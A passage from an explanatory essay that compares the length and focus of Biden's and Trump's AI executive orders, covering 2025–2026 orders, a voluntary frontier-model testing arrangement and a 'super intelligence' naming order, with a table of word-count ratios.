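Trump later signed more orders, including EO 14365 in December 2025, in which he directed officials to challenge state AI laws and called for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"*, 2025).

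In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement for the government to test frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, for up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft had included a mandatory 90-day review and reporting requirements similar to Biden's, which the final version softened. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had by then left the White House, helped secure the shorter window and the voluntary approach. The order also states that its section on testing does not authorize mandatory licensing of new AI models.

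The June order shows why length is a poor guide to policy. A mandatory review would have put a heavier duty on developers than anything in Biden's order, and changing only a few words could have made it voluntary.

The most recent major order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has a different purpose. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, and it directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence." *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The White House announced an accord with AI companies the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the event to promote working with those companies instead of regulating them. Such an accord is also AI policy,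 but a word count of executive orders would not include it.

In early October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

### A fairer comparison of length

Comparing only EO 14110 and EO 14179 understates how much the Trump administration has written about AI. The table below adds Trump's main AI documents from the rest of 2025. The three July orders total about 4,500 words, judging by their page counts, and EO 14365 has roughly 1,400. The combined totals could easily be off by 1,000 words.

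| Trump documents included | Approximate words | Biden's EO 14110 compared with them |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14179 | 650 | 30 to 1 |
| EO 14179, the three July 2025 orders and EO 14365 | 6,500 | 3 to 1 |
| All of these and the AI Action Plan | 15,000 | 1.3 to 1 |

Most of the 30-to-1 difference disappears in both the middle and last rows. The middle row is better for comparing legal instructions because it includes only executive orders. The last row is better for comparing how much policy each president set out, but it counts the plan's recommendations as equal to Biden's directives.

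The table leaves out several Trump documents that would narrow the gap further. These include his April 2025 order on AI education, the November 2025 launch of the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research, and his 2026 orders. If the June order is about 1,500 words long, like the others, it would raise the last total to around 16,500. With all of these included, Trump's documents together might be as long as EO 14110.

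But the table lists only one of Biden's AI documents. In October 2024, he also signed a national security memorandum on AI, which EO 14110 had told officials to prepare. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum required national security agencies to run pilot projects with frontier AI. Adding it and EO 14141, his order on AI infrastructure, would probably make Biden's total much longer than Trump's again, since both are long. The OMB memoranda would add still more, though a fair count would then also include the Trump versions that replaced them.

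The word totals also don't show how the policies differ in subject. Biden's order has separate sections on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, while none of the AI Action Plan's 30 or so headings is mainly about any of them. The plan has much more on energy, chip manufacturing and competition with China.
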